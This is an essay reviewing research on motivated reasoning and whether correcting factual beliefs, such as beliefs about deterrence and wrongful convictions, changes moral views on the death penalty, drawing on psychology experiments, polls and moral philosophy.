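Ditto et al. (2018), in *At Least Bias is Bipartisan*, combined many experiments and found that people judge information more favorably when it supports their politics. The average correlation was 0.245, with little difference between liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255). Many psychologists would take this as evidence that people believe what they want to believe, but Druckman and McGrath object that people who want only the truth could produce much of the same data.

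Their argument starts from Bayes' rule, the standard account of how a rational person should change a belief in response to evidence. In one simple version:

new estimate = old estimate + w × (new information − old estimate)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and is larger when the person trusts the new information more and the old estimate less. Suppose two people think that human activity accounts for 20% of recent warming, and both read a report that puts it at 80%. One gives the report a weight of 0.5 and moves to 50%, while the other gives it 0.1 and moves to 26%. The second person may distrust the report because its conclusion is unwelcome, which would be motivated cognition, or may distrust climate scientists whatever they conclude. Someone who sees only the two estimates cannot tell which.

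In an experiment by Bolsen and Druckman, a message about the scientific consensus on climate change persuaded Democrats and less knowledgeable Republicans, but not knowledgeable Republicans. The knowledgeable Republicans could have been defending their beliefs or could have had little trust in climate scientists.

Different starting beliefs can also make people disagree about the quality of a study, even if none of them wants a particular answer. Suppose a supporter of the death penalty thinks there is an 80% chance that executions deter murder, and an opponent thinks there is a 20% chance. Both initially think a new study is equally likely to be sound or worthless. Sound studies reach the right answer 90% of the time, and worthless ones 50% of the time. If the study finds that executions deter murder, Bayes' rule implies that the supporter should now think it 60% likely to be sound, and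 the opponent only 34%.

The supporters and opponents in the 1979 death penalty experiment may have criticized unwelcome studies partly for this reason. But the example does not explain why their views ended up further apart. Both people in the example would move toward the study's conclusion, with the supporter's belief in deterrence rising from 80% to 90% and the opponent's from 20% to 37%. Druckman and McGrath point out that in more complex models, people can rationally move in opposite directions if they learn different things from the same information. For example, someone might treat advice from a political opponent as a reason to do the opposite.

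In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) apply a similar objection to two common kinds of experiment. In one, people read about identical research methods that lead to either a welcome or an unwelcome result. In the other, they read identical information that either a friendly or a hostile party has endorsed. Researchers want the change of result or party to affect only people's motives. But an unwelcome result is often also surprising, and a party's endorsement is a clue to what a policy will do.

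This challenge weakens claims about motivated cognition more than claims about reverse influence. Druckman and McGrath note that people judge whether to trust a source partly by whether it seems to share their goals or values. An opponent of the death penalty might therefore trust a civil liberties group's figures. That could be sensible, but a person with different values would have trusted someone else and reached different factual beliefs. Values would still have shaped beliefs, even if neither person wanted to reach a particular conclusion. If people differ only because of factual beliefs they already held, there may be no reverse influence, unless their values shaped those earlier beliefs.

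Tappin (2018), in *At the Intersection of Moral Psychology and Belief Formation*, argues that researchers should call a belief biased only if they can show that people depart from a clearly defined standard. Tappin's six studies of political beliefs left open whether people's desires and identities had biased them. *Bayesian or biased?* used Bayes' rule as the standard and found that people who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking came closer to it. This counts against Kahan's expectation that careful reasoners are especially good at slanting evidence. *Sorting fact from fiction* (2026) found that people with higher cognitive ability were better at judging news on politicized topics, even when it contradicted their own position, but that on some topics their ability made motivated reasoning worse. Motivated reasoning was also stronger on more complex topics.

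### Experiments that separate wishes from inference

Researchers can get around the challenge by changing people's goals instead of the information they receive. Druckman and McGrath describe an experiment in which people read about a 2007 American energy law, and some read that Democrats or Republicans had endorsed it. Without further instructions, people supported the law if their own party had endorsed it and opposed it if the other party had. The endorsements had no effect on people who knew they would have to justify their view of the law.

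If people had relied on their party only because they thought it the best guide to the truth, they would have had no obvious reason to ignore it when they had to explain themselves. But they may have paid closer attention to the other facts and needed the party's guidance less. The experiment also asked some people to justify their party loyalty, which may have encouraged them to favor their party. Merola argues in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that nobody has yet changed people's motives cleanly enough to settle the question.

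Other studies test for behavior that violates Bayes' rule. Under this rule, the order in which people receive information should not affect their final beliefs, so Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, varied when people learned about real endorsements of ballot propositions. If an endorsement gives people a reason to want a certain conclusion, it may change how they treat the information they receive afterward.

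In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) gave people messages from which a rational person would learn nothing. In one question, participants read that the American murder and manslaughter rate was 54 per million in 2008, before Barack Obama became president. They then estimated the rate for 2016, choosing a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. After that, they read a message saying either that the true answer was higher than their estimate or that it was lower.

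The message came from a source chosen at random, either "True News", which always told the truth, or "Fake News", which never did. Participants did not know which source they had, and rated the chance that it was True News. Suppose someone's estimate was 60. If this person thinks the true rate is equally likely to be above or below 60, then each source has a 50% chance of sending the message "higher", so the message gives no clue to its source. Prior beliefs cannot make one message more believable than the other, because each message compares the true rate with the person's own estimate. Trust in familiar news outlets is also irrelevant, since neither source is a real one.

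Across nine political topics and 7,902 ratings, participants nevertheless thought that messages favoring their party were 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages against it. Republicans, for example, would presumably prefer to hear that the murder rate under Obama was higher than they had thought. The difference was reliable for eight of the nine topics and larger among stronger partisans. On neutral questions, such as the latitude of the center of the United States, trust fell between the levels for favorable and unfavorable messages. Thaler found the same pattern in a new sample a year later.

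People also trusted Fake News about 6 points more than True News on the political topics. Fake News messages always claimed that the truth lay even further in the direction of a person's existing error, so someone whose estimate was too high was told that the real number was higher still. If past wishes had pushed the estimate up, the same wishes would make this message attractive. The pattern did not appear on neutral topics, which suggests that it did not come simply from a general habit of defending one's guesses.

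The test depends on people's first estimates being their real best guesses. Some may have answered quickly, then thought harder when the message appeared and remembered facts that favored their party. Thaler found that people spent about the same time on welcome messages (14.6 seconds) as on unwelcome ones (14.8 seconds), but they could have spent that time thinking about different things. Thaler also used party loyalty to predict what each person would like to be true, so the results are strong evidence that wishes can affect political beliefs, but weaker evidence that those wishes come from moral judgments.

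A version about capital punishment could test this more directly. Researchers could give people one of Liu and Ditto's essays. They could then ask how many people courts have sentenced to death and later cleared, and tell each person that the answer is higher or lower than their estimate. If the essay changed which message people trusted, new information in it could not easily explain the change, because people would have read the essay before giving their estimates.

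### Paying people for accurate answers

All of these experiments rely on what people say, which is not always what they believe. Druckman and McGrath call this motivated responding. Someone asked a factual question about climate change may answer a different question, such as which party they support. If an opponent of the death penalty exaggerates the number of wrongful executions to make a point, the moral judgment has changed their answer but not their belief.

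Paying people for correct answers makes such exaggeration costly. If payment narrows the gap between two political groups' answers, some of the unpaid answers were probably insincere, although payment may also make people think harder. If the gap remains, people may believe their answers or value making a political statement more than the money. Thaler cites an experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues in which people gave up money to make political statements.

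Thaler paid participants for accuracy, and the 9-point difference in trust still appeared. Participants earned points that raised their chance of winning a $10 bonus. If someone rated the chance that the source was True News as *p*, the score was 100 × (1 − (1 − *p*)²) when it was True News and 100 × (1 − *p*²) when it was Fake News. Under this rule, people maximize their expected score by reporting what they believe, but small exaggerations barely lower it. A person who believes the chance is 50% can expect 75 points for saying so and 74 for answering 60%. If people had moved slightly fewer than half of their answers one 10-point step in their party's favor, that would have produced the whole difference.

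Thaler's better evidence of sincerity comes from second guesses. After seeing the message, half of the participants could revise their original estimate, again for points. Those who only wanted to support their party should already have done so with their first estimate and had no reason to move further in its favor. Yet participants were more likely to follow a message when it suited their party. Some may have used the second guess to show even more support, but sincere trust in the message is a simpler explanation.

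The evidence for sincerity is more mixed in the experiment by Barron and colleagues, who did not pay for accuracy. One group knew that another person would see their answers before deciding how much to give to related charities. This gave them a reason to exaggerate, but the gap between left and right in their answers was no wider than among people who had rated the moral statements without this audience. But reminding people of their values did not widen the gap between left and right in their own donations, as it might have if their beliefs had really changed. The chance to donate may have reminded everyone of the moral issue, which would have removed the difference between those who had already been reminded and those who had not.

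Barron and colleagues could not easily have paid for correct answers, because they mostly chose factual questions that scientists had not settled. The same problem arises when researchers ask whether the death penalty deters crime. They could instead pay for accurate answers about how many death sentences courts have overturned, but people may find it harder to believe what they like about a number they could look up.

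## When contrary evidence changes minds

People can judge unwelcome evidence harshly and still move toward its conclusion, as both sides at first did in the 1979 death penalty experiment. Later researchers measured the two reactions separately, and some have tried to work out how much contrary evidence people need before they change their minds.

### Harsher ratings for offensive findings

Colombo, Bucher and Inbar (2015), in *Explanatory Judgment, Moral Offense and Value-Free Science*, tested whether people think less of a scientific study when its conclusion offends them. They gave 101 people six short reports of made-up research. Three reports supported offensive conclusions, such as that men are more successful than women because they are more motivated and have greater cognitive capacities. The other three supported harmless ones, such as that eating pizza every day protects against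 flu. People rated the offensive research less convincing, with an average of 3.36 on a five-point scale compared with 3.73 for the harmless research, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. They also rated it less plausible, less well conducted, weaker as evidence and less deserving of funding.

Prior beliefs could explain some of the difference, because the offensive conclusions were also harder to believe. The researchers had tried to prevent this by asking 40 Dutch students how credible each conclusion was and choosing offensive and harmless ones with similar ratings. But the ratings still averaged about 1.7 out of 5 for the offensive conclusions and 2.4 for the harmless ones, mainly because the students readily believed that eating breakfast helps people keep a healthy weight.

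The effect was weaker in a second study, with 141 students in the Netherlands and Germany. They found the offensive research less plausible, but the gap in how convincing they found it was half as large as in the first study and could be due to chance. Their other three ratings did not reliably differ. Some students expected extra money if their ratings matched experts' ratings, but this did not reduce the bias, which was already small. Colombo and colleagues suggest a better test, in which everyone first rates a harmless hypothesis and only half then learn of something objectionable connected with it. If that half judged the same report more harshly than the others did, the hypothesis's initial credibility could not explain the difference.

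Moral commitments may also make people too lenient toward evidence they welcome. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* (Decety, Cohen and Cao, 2025) describes seven experiments in which 3,570 people in France evaluated research on hiring discrimination in universities. The more committed people were to gender equality, the more convincing they found reports of discrimination, and their prior beliefs did not fully explain this. They were also more likely to conclude that women faced discrimination when the evidence contradicted that conclusion. The experiments did not change anyone's commitment, so some other difference between more and less committed people could have contributed to these results.

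### A tipping point in a simulated election

People who discount each piece of unwelcome evidence might still change their minds if they see enough of it. In *The Affective Tipping Point*, Redlawsk, Civettini and Emmerson (2010) looked for a tipping point, the amount of contrary information at which people stop defending a view and start revising it. They recruited 207 adults in eastern Iowa and analyzed the results of 189, excluding people who did not finish, did not take the task seriously, or read unusually few or many items.

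Participants had 25 minutes to learn about four fictional candidates in their party's presidential primary. Headlines came and went on a computer screen, and participants clicked on them to read about the candidates' policies, characters and endorsements. After about seven minutes, they chose a favorite and rated each candidate from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to five groups, in which 0, 10, 20, 40 or 80% of the available information would clash with their preferences. A supporter of abortion rights, for example, might find out that her favorite opposed abortion.

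People also came across clashing information that the researchers had not planted, because few voters agree with a consistently liberal or conservative candidate about everything:

| Share of information set to clash | Average share that actually clashed | Favorite's rating by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15.5% | Rose slightly |
| 10% | 24.2% | Rose slightly |
| 20% | 34.3% | No significant change |
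| 40% | 39.3% | Fell |
| 80% | 74.6% | Fell |

The first three groups did not differ reliably from one another, so comparing them does not show that a little bad news made people like their favorite more. The evidence for this comes from a curve that the researchers fitted to the individual results. If *x* is the percentage of information that clashed, and other things are equal, the curve is:

change in rating = constant + 1.207*x* − 0.055*x*² + 0.0005*x*³

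Redlawsk and colleagues estimated that a voter's rating of a candidate peaks when about 13% of the information about the candidate clashes with the voter's views. In their model, the rating at this tipping point is about 7 points higher than when nothing clashes. It then starts to fall, but it doesn't drop below its starting level until about 28% of the information clashes.

The 13% figure is uncertain. Even the group assigned no clashing information averaged more than 13%, so random assignment provides little evidence about the part of the curve where the peak lies. A different type of curve might put the peak elsewhere. The experiment provides much stronger evidence that a large amount of unwelcome information lowers ratings.

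Participants showed some signs of resisting information that clashed with their preferences. They spent 9.2 seconds on a 30-word item that clashed and 8.6 seconds on one that did not, after adjustment for reading speed. People who had seen a small amount of clashing information also remembered more good things about their favorite candidate than other participants did, perhaps because they had recalled these things to defend the candidate.

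The researchers suggest that anxiety eventually overcomes this resistance by making people pay closer attention. Participants reported their mood before the campaign and again after voting. Mood did not change among those who had seen the least clashing information. Negative feelings increased among those who had seen more, but increased less among those who had seen the most, perhaps because they had already switched to another candidate. This fits the theory, but the anxiety could have resulted from disappointment rather than caused the change of mind. The researchers also tried to make half the participants anxious beforehand by telling them that research funding depended on their performance, but this did not have the intended effect.

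The tipping point study measured how much people liked fictional politicians they had just encountered, not whether they thought a claim was true or an act was wrong. Learning that a candidate disagrees with you is a direct reason to like the candidate less, whereas evidence about deterrence matters to someone's view of executions only if that view depends on consequences. The researchers expect strong partisans in a real election to have a much higher tipping point. The estimate also comes from a single modest sample. *The Tipping Point* (Emmerson, 2006) reports similar results, but from the same experiment.

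### Moving toward the evidence from the start

Other research suggests that people usually start shifting their beliefs toward contrary evidence right away. Some psychologists and political scientists had worried that corrections often backfire, leaving people more convinced of an error. In a 2010 experiment by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, a correction about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq backfired among conservatives. In a follow-up, it backfired only among conservatives who considered Iraq the country's most important issue.

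*The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2017) found no backfire on any of 52 issues in five experiments with more than 10,100 people. Participants read misleading statements by politicians from both parties, and some also read corrections. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), the corrections significantly improved liberals' beliefs on 85% of issues, moderates' on 96% and conservatives' on 83%. Political loyalty still had some influence. The researchers told Poynter (2016) that people were especially willing to accept corrections that contradicted the other side.

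Coppock (2019) argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* that people with very different politics respond to the same information by moving in the same direction and by about the same amount. The typical shift is about 5 percentage points, and a third to a half of it remains after ten days. In one experiment, people read an op-ed by Senator Rand Paul calling for a flat income tax of 14.5%. Republicans favored a flat tax more than Democrats did to begin with. The op-ed moved both groups toward it by about the same amount, between half a point and one point on a seven-point scale, so they remained about as far apart as before.

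Coppock also points out that people can be persuaded by evidence they rate poorly. Someone may argue with an uncle about immigration and come away disliking him and his reasoning, but slightly more worried about border security. When researchers say that people "reject" evidence, they often mean only that people dislike it. The harsh ratings in the study of offensive findings therefore do not show that the reports did not influence people's beliefs.

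Experiments on the death penalty support the same conclusion. The 1979 researchers asked people how much their own views had changed. Later researchers who measured the views directly did not find that the two sides had moved apart, according to Velez and Liu (2024) in *Confronting Core Issues*. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, ran three large experiments that included capital punishment among their topics and found no sign that contrary information strengthened people's views. An earlier study reported that White Americans became more supportive of the death penalty when they learned that it disproportionately affects Black Americans. *Revisiting white backlash* describes two failed attempts to reproduce this result, one with nearly three times as many people as the original study.

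These findings count against the idea that people with strong views routinely harden them when they meet contrary facts, but not against reverse influence in general. In the two-equation model, reverse influence weakens the effect of evidence on beliefs but does not change its direction. If forward and reverse influence are each as strong in supporters as in opponents, the model predicts that the same evidence will change both groups' beliefs by the same amount in the same direction, because their values affect their initial beliefs but not how much new evidence changes them.

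### Civil and hostile arguments

One objection to this research is that participants may not have cared enough about the issues to defend their views. In *The Fairest Test*, Velez, who trained with leading proponents of motivated reasoning, describes trying to give the theory the most generous test possible. In five experiments, Velez and Liu asked each participant to name a political issue they cared deeply about. A language model, GPT-3 or a later version, then wrote arguments about that participant's position.

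The first two experiments used short arguments and drew their main results from 1,782 and 1,137 people. In the first experiment, people made dismissive comments about 25% of the arguments when all of the arguments opposed their position, compared with 9% when all supported it. Yet people's views did not become stronger in either experiment, and in some conditions people became slightly less certain. But those in the first experiment began with an average certainty of 97 out of 100, which left almost no room for an increase.

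In the third experiment, about 2,000 people read either a firm but civil paragraph against their position or an unrelated text. The last two experiments, with 2,017 and 1,922 people, added hostile arguments. For example, a supporter of free public college might read that the idea was absurd and that it was time to stop expecting handouts. The researchers also added measures on which scores had more room to rise. These asked how willing people were to defend their position in public, such as in an interview, and to make sacrifices for it.

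| Experiment | Argument | What the researchers measured | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | Civil | Strength of view (1 to 7) | −0.51 |
| Third | Civil | Certainty (1 to 9) | About 0 |
| Fourth | Hostile | Willingness to defend the view | +0.19 |
| Fourth | Hostile | Willingness to bear costs | +0.18 |
| Fifth | Civil | Willingness to defend the view | −0.22 |
| Fifth | Civil | Willingness to bear costs | +0.09 (not significant) |
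| Fifth | Hostile | Willingness to defend the view | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Fifth | Hostile | Willingness to bear costs | +0.20 |

Velez and Liu conclude that civil arguments leave strong views unchanged or soften them, while hostile ones can harden them. The evidence that hostile arguments harden views is less consistent than the evidence that civil ones don't. In the fifth experiment, hostile arguments raised only one of the two measures, and the difference between hostile and civil arguments on that measure could be due to chance. People may also become more willing to fight for a view without becoming more confident that it is true. Someone who has just been insulted may simply want to retaliate, and Velez and Liu suggest that people may respond in the tone they encounter.

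The arguments show that civil disagreement can soften a strongly held view. Because they mixed facts with opinions and appeals to fairness, they don't show whether factual evidence alone would do so.

### When beliefs change but attitudes do not

A person can accept a correction and keep the attitude that the false claim seemed to support. In *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, Nyhan, Porter and colleagues studied this during the 2016 presidential campaign with fact-checks of claims Donald Trump made in his convention speech and in a debate. The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, even among Trump's supporters, but had no measurable effect on how favorably they viewed him. Other studies have found that fact-checks hardly change attitudes toward the politicians who made the false claims. Similarly, Berlinski and colleagues found in 2023 that correcting specific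 claims of voter fraud did not restore people's confidence in elections.

One possible reason is that a single false claim has little effect on a voter's overall opinion. A voter who likes a candidate for ten reasons can lose one without noticeably changing their opinion, and an experiment may be too small to detect the change. Alternatively, the claim may never have been a reason for the attitude. If a supporter believed Trump's figures because they already liked him, correcting the figures would remove an effect of the attitude, not a cause. In the two-equation model, forward influence would then be close to zero. The result for Trump's supporters fits both explanations.

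Researchers could test whether people's stated reasons support an attitude by correcting beliefs that they had earlier named as important reasons for it. If the attitude still did not change, those beliefs were probably not supporting it. Some recent experiments have found that political information can change attitudes, and suggest that its effect depends on whether it concerns beliefs that people consider relevant. Attitudes are therefore unlikely to be always independent of facts.

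The flat tax op-ed changed people's attitudes and the fact-checks did not, but these results don't necessarily conflict. Paul argued for the tax mainly on grounds of fairness, so readers could have come to favor it without changing any factual belief. A fact-check, by contrast, corrects a claim without arguing for a policy or a candidate. The experiments also measured different attitudes, toward a policy in the op-ed study and toward a politician in the fact-checking study.

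Neither kind of attitude is quite a moral judgment. Pratt and colleagues changed moral judgments by giving people new facts, but on a less divisive subject than executions. A supporter of the death penalty who learns that research has not shown whether executions deter murder could stop citing deterrence and still think that murderers deserve to die. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to correct people's beliefs about deterrence, then measure both those beliefs and whether people judge executions to be inherently moral. They would also have to repeat the measurements weeks later, since much of the effect of persuasive information fades within ten days.

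## Whether correcting facts drives moral change

The error-correction thesis combines two logically independent claims. The causal claim is that correcting factual errors makes people change their moral views. The improvement claim is that these changes are for the better because they result from correcting errors. Some philosophers add a convergence claim, that most moral disagreement would end if people agreed on the facts.

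### Who holds these claims, and why

The convergence claim appeals to moral realists, who think that moral claims can be objectively true. Lasting disagreement is a problem for them, because people looking for the same truth should come closer to agreeing. Boyd (1988), in *How to Be a Moral Realist*, replies that agreement on nonmoral questions would remove almost all disagreement about the moral issues of ordinary life. Brink (1989), in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics*, blames bad reasoning and self-interest as well as disagreement about facts, and claims only that people could in principle settle most moral disputes. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, suggests that discontent might push societies toward agreement. Neglecting a group's interests tends to provoke discontent, which puts pressure on a society's rules to take those interests into account. But Railton does not expect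 every society to end up with the same morality.

Buchanan and Powell (2018), in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, defend a version of the causal and improvement claims. They argue that false beliefs about the abilities of women and of other races helped people justify excluding them, and that moral views became more inclusive partly because people discovered these beliefs were false. They do not think information is enough, however. On their account, people become less inclusive when they believe outsiders threaten them with violence or disease, and these beliefs may also be false.

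Correcting a factual error does not always improve a moral view. Suppose someone opposes executions only because they think executions raise the murder rate. They might start to support executions after learning that research shows no such effect. Their new view contains one less error, but whether it is better depends on whether executions are right, which the correction did not address. If someone holds a bad moral premise, correcting a factual error can lead them to a bad conclusion that the error had prevented. The history that Buchanan and Powell describe supports the weaker claim that correcting the most influential errors of the past usually helped, because those errors mostly served to exclude people.

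*How to Argue about Disagreement* (Doris and Plakias, 2008) rejects the convergence claim, using examples from two studies. The philosopher Richard Brandt studied the Hopi in Arizona in the 1940s. Hopi children played roughly with captured birds, often breaking their legs, and adults did not object. Brandt looked for a factual belief that might explain this, such as that birds feel little pain, but did not find one. In a study of honor, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen sent employers letters from an invented job applicant who admitted to killing a man in a fight, after the man had slept with his fiancée and taunted him about it. Southern employers replied more sympathetically than Northern ones, although they had all read the same account. Their replies did not differ in this way when the applicant had stolen cars instead.

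Neither example is decisive. The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams objects that Brandt could not be sure the Hopi understood the game as an outsider did. Southern employers might also hold the factual belief that a man who ignores an insult invites worse treatment. Nisbett and Cohen trace the culture of honor to herding communities where this was probably true. Doris and Plakias can reply that the attitude has outlived those conditions, which suggests that it no longer depends on the belief.

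The influence of moral judgments on factual beliefs reveals an ambiguity in the convergence claim. People who agree on all the facts about executions probably tend to agree on whether executions are right, but their moral agreement may have produced the factual agreement. Boyd needs the stronger claim that if evidence alone brought opponents to agree on the facts, they would then agree morally too.

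### The argument from reverse influence

The research on reverse influence suggests an objection to the causal claim:

1. In moralized disputes, people hold most of their false factual beliefs because of their moral views.
2. If someone holds a factual belief because of a moral view, the view does not depend on the belief.
3. If a moral view does not depend on a belief, correcting the belief leaves the view standing.
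4. Therefore, in moralized disputes, correcting false factual beliefs leaves most moral views standing.

If this is right, the convergence claim also fails for these disputes, which are the ones where people most want agreement.

The evidence for the first premise is incomplete. The experiments show that moral judgments can shift factual beliefs, but not that these judgments cause most false beliefs. People also pick up false beliefs from the news and from friends, or form them through honest mistakes.

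The second premise is mistaken because a factual belief that began as a justification for a moral view can later help sustain that view. Christian teaching condemned masturbation long before eighteenth-century doctors began to blame it for blindness, epilepsy and insanity. The moral view probably made the medical claims easier to believe. But the supposed dangers then gave people a nonreligious reason to condemn masturbation, and secular condemnation weakened after doctors abandoned these claims. Attitudes to sex were also changing in other ways, so the correction cannot explain all of that decline.

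### Losing the belief in deterrence

The death penalty is a good test of the objection because Americans changed their minds about one of its supposed benefits. For *Public Opinion and Capital Punishment*, Ellsworth and Ross (1983) surveyed 500 people in Northern California, of whom 59% favored the death penalty, 31% opposed it and 10% were undecided. Most knew little about the facts, and they said that learning they were wrong about deterrence would not change their position. They also tended to endorse every reason that favored their own side. Ellsworth and Ross concluded that people's attitude to the death penalty does not come from reasoned beliefs and may instead be an emotional expression of how they see themselves politically.

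Endorsing every reason is weak evidence for this, because someone with one real reason may also agree with several others. The answers about deterrence are stronger evidence, but they are predictions of how people would react. Someone who is sure that executions deter murder may find it hard to imagine learning otherwise, and may not know what they would then think.

Gross and Ellsworth (1994) reviewed two decades of research in *Hardening of the Attitudes* and found that factual information about deterrence or discrimination was generally irrelevant to people's attitudes toward the death penalty, and that people knew this. Support for the death penalty had risen since 1966, while supporters' stated reasons had moved from deterrence toward retribution, the idea that murderers deserve to die. Clarke, Lambert and Whitt describe the same shift in *Executing the Innocent* (2000–01).

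Later polls are consistent with this. *Attitudes Toward the Death Penalty for Persons Convicted of Murder* reports that 61% of Americans thought in 1986 that the death penalty was an effective deterrent, while 62% thought in 2004 that it did not deter murder. Support for the penalty hardly changed. Gallup measured it at 72% in January 1985 and, according to *Public Opinion* (Baumgartner and De Boef, 2006), at 74% in 2005.

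A Harris poll from December 2003, reported in the Death Penalty Information Center's *Public Opinion* (2025), found that 69% of Americans supported the death penalty but only 41% thought it deterred crime. At least 28% of Americans, or about two in five supporters, must therefore have supported it without believing in deterrence. That is surprisingly many, given how few people in the surveys by Liu and colleagues saw a conflict between the morality of executions and their consequences. Some of these supporters may have believed in other benefits, such as saving the cost of prison.

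### Some facts matter more than others

Supporters of the causal claim can reply that reverse influence is only partial, so it reduces the effect of a correction but doesn't eliminate it, as in the two-equation model. Two polls that asked people to imagine different facts suggest how large the remaining effect might be. One is the Harris poll, and the other appears in a 1989 analysis by Hans Zeisel and Alec Gallup, described in Bunk's *How and Why Public Opinion on the Death Penalty Changed*.

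| What people had to suppose | Ordinary support | Support if this were true |
|---|---|---|
| The death penalty does not deter murder (1989 analysis) | 71% | 55% |
| Courts convict a substantial number of innocent people of murder (2003) | 69% | 37% |

Assuming that only people who believed in deterrence had a reason to react to the first supposition, about a quarter of them would have withdrawn their support. At that rate, the drop of at least 23 percentage points in that belief between 1986 and 2004 would have lowered overall support by only about 6 points. Differences between polls and everything else that affects opinion could easily hide a change that small. The steady support for executions is therefore good evidence that few people relied on deterrence, but not that nobody did.

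The possibility of convicting innocent people had twice as large an effect, and would have led nearly half of the death penalty's supporters to stop supporting it. The two polls came from different years and asked hypothetical questions, so the exact ratio means little. But it makes sense that innocence would matter more than deterrence. Someone who thinks that murderers deserve to die has a strong reason to care about guilt, because an innocent prisoner does not deserve to die, but no particular reason to care whether executions deter others.

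In *Furman v. Georgia*, the 1972 case that struck down existing death penalty laws, Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall predicted that most Americans would reject capital punishment if they knew the facts. He made an exception for people who supported it as retribution. Clarke and colleagues argue that evidence of wrongful convictions should move these people too. The objection that moral views shape factual beliefs therefore applies better to deterrence than to innocence. Whether correcting a fact can change a moral view depends partly on whether the fact matters to that view, and deterrence never mattered to many supporters of capital punishment.

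### Views that people have to defend

Another reply uses Kunda's limit. If people can believe only what they can justify to themselves, losing a justification should make a view harder to hold, even if they adopted that justification after making up their minds. Gross and Ellsworth (2004) describe something like this in *Second Thoughts*. By 1996, support for capital punishment had become a "cultural truism", a view so common that hardly anyone questioned it, so supporters had little practice defending it when critics began to publicize wrongful convictions.

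How much a factual correction weakens a moral position depends on what other arguments support it. Death penalty supporters who stopped believing in deterrence could appeal to retribution, which no study of murder rates can refute. The belief that courts convict the right people is harder to replace, because retribution also requires it. Supporters could still say that wrongful convictions are rare or that better procedures would prevent them. Correcting a factual belief is therefore most likely to change a moral view when the person's other arguments also depend on that belief.

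### People who have not yet taken a side

Corrections could also change a society's moral views without changing many minds. Young people who have not yet formed a view can learn the corrected facts first and judge the practice accordingly, and they gradually replace older people who keep their opinions. The objection does not apply to these young people because they have no moral view to defend.

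Recent polls offer some evidence for this reply. In October 2026, support for the death penalty was 49%, its first reading below half since 1971 (Jones, 2026, *U.S. Death Penalty Support Drops Below Majority Level*). The decline came mainly from Democrats and younger generations (Catholic Standard, 2026, *Poll*).

But newcomers alone cannot explain the first part of the decline. Support in Gallup's polls fell from 80% in 1994 to a low of about 65% in 2000. Roughly one adult in eight had turned 18 during those six years. If all of these newcomers had opposed executions and everyone else had kept their opinion, support would have fallen only to about 70%, so some people who already had a view must have changed it.

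Most newcomers have also already absorbed some moral outlook from parents, friends and churches, who influence which facts they hear. A teenager whose family talks mainly about exonerated prisoners and another whose family talks mainly about murder victims may both learn only true things and still reach opposite conclusions.

### Choosing not to know

Moody-Adams (1994) offers a different kind of reply in *Culture, Responsibility, and Affected Ignorance*. Affected ignorance means choosing not to know what one can and should know. An official might demand results from interrogators but deliberately avoid asking how they get them, or a slaveholder might refuse to consider whether slavery could be wrong. Some philosophers had suggested that people in slaveholding societies, such as ancient Greece, could not have been expected to see that slavery was wrong. Moody-Adams replies that cultures do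 not make their members incapable of questioning their practices, and that many had an interest in not questioning them.

On this view, an error is often both factual and moral. A slaveholder who believes that enslaved people are content is factually wrong, and is also at fault for not finding out. This explains how moral judgments could commonly shape factual beliefs while correcting those beliefs could still be part of moral progress. But it also implies that information is not enough, because people who are avoiding the truth need some reason to stop, and that reason may have to be a moral one.

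It is less clear how far the charge of affected ignorance applies to ordinary opinion on the death penalty. Gross and Ellsworth observed that people felt strongly about the subject, knew little about it and felt no need to know more. This attitude resembles affected ignorance, but most citizens play no part in executions and have many other things to learn about. If a retributivist ignores research on deterrence, that research may also be irrelevant to their view. The charge fits better when a prosecutor opposes a DNA test that could show whether a condemned prisoner is guilty, because the prosecutor has the power to find out and a clear duty to care about the answer.

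### When the people affected speak up

If comfortable people tend not to look at the facts, someone else may have to make them. In *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress* (2014), a study of how Britain came to abolish slavery, Elizabeth Anderson argues that power biases moral thinking. People who benefit from a practice tend to find excuses for it, and discussing it among themselves does little to correct this because they share the bias. She thinks contention can help, by which she means openly challenging the practice through petitions, boycotts, lawsuits, strikes or even revolt. It works best when the people the practice harms take part.

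Openly challenging a practice can correct factual beliefs and moral views together. Enslaved people's revolts and escapes contradicted the claim that they were content, and books such as Olaudah Equiano's 1789 autobiography contradicted the claim that Africans were incapable of living as free people. The people who revolted, escaped and wrote were also making a moral demand that slaveholders justify themselves to those they had enslaved. A revolt was harder for a slaveholder to ignore than a fellow planter's report, which he could dismiss as mistaken.

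Anderson's account also improves on the simple improvement claim because it lets historians ask whether a moral change came about through a process that reduces known biases, such as hearing from people whom the powerful used to ignore. If it did, that is some reason to think the new view is better, even before anyone settles which view is correct. A change that came from silencing people would not have this support, even if it happened to correct a factual error.

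The campaign against the death penalty included this kind of contention. In November 1998, about 30 people freed from death row by the courts appeared together at a conference in Chicago. They were evidence of wrongful convictions, and also people the state had planned to kill. The relatives of murder victims are affected too, and some demand executions while others campaign against them. Hearing from everyone affected can correct the bias of people who had thought about only one group, but it does not show how to weigh one group's claims against another's.

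Contention makes the causal claim harder to test because it combines facts with moral arguments. If opinion shifts after a freed prisoner speaks, listeners may have learned how often courts make mistakes, or they may have started to care about someone they had thought of only as a murderer.

### Signs that facts led the change

One sign that facts caused a moral change is that they became known before it. The order of events in the 1990s is fairly encouraging for the claim that learning about innocent people on death row reduced support for the death penalty. Violent crime fell sharply between 1994 and 1996 without a matching fall in support, according to Gross and Ellsworth. Attention to innocent people on death row then rose steeply in the mid to late 1990s, as DNA tests provided proof that was hard to dispute. By October 2001, support had fallen to 68% in Gallup's polling.

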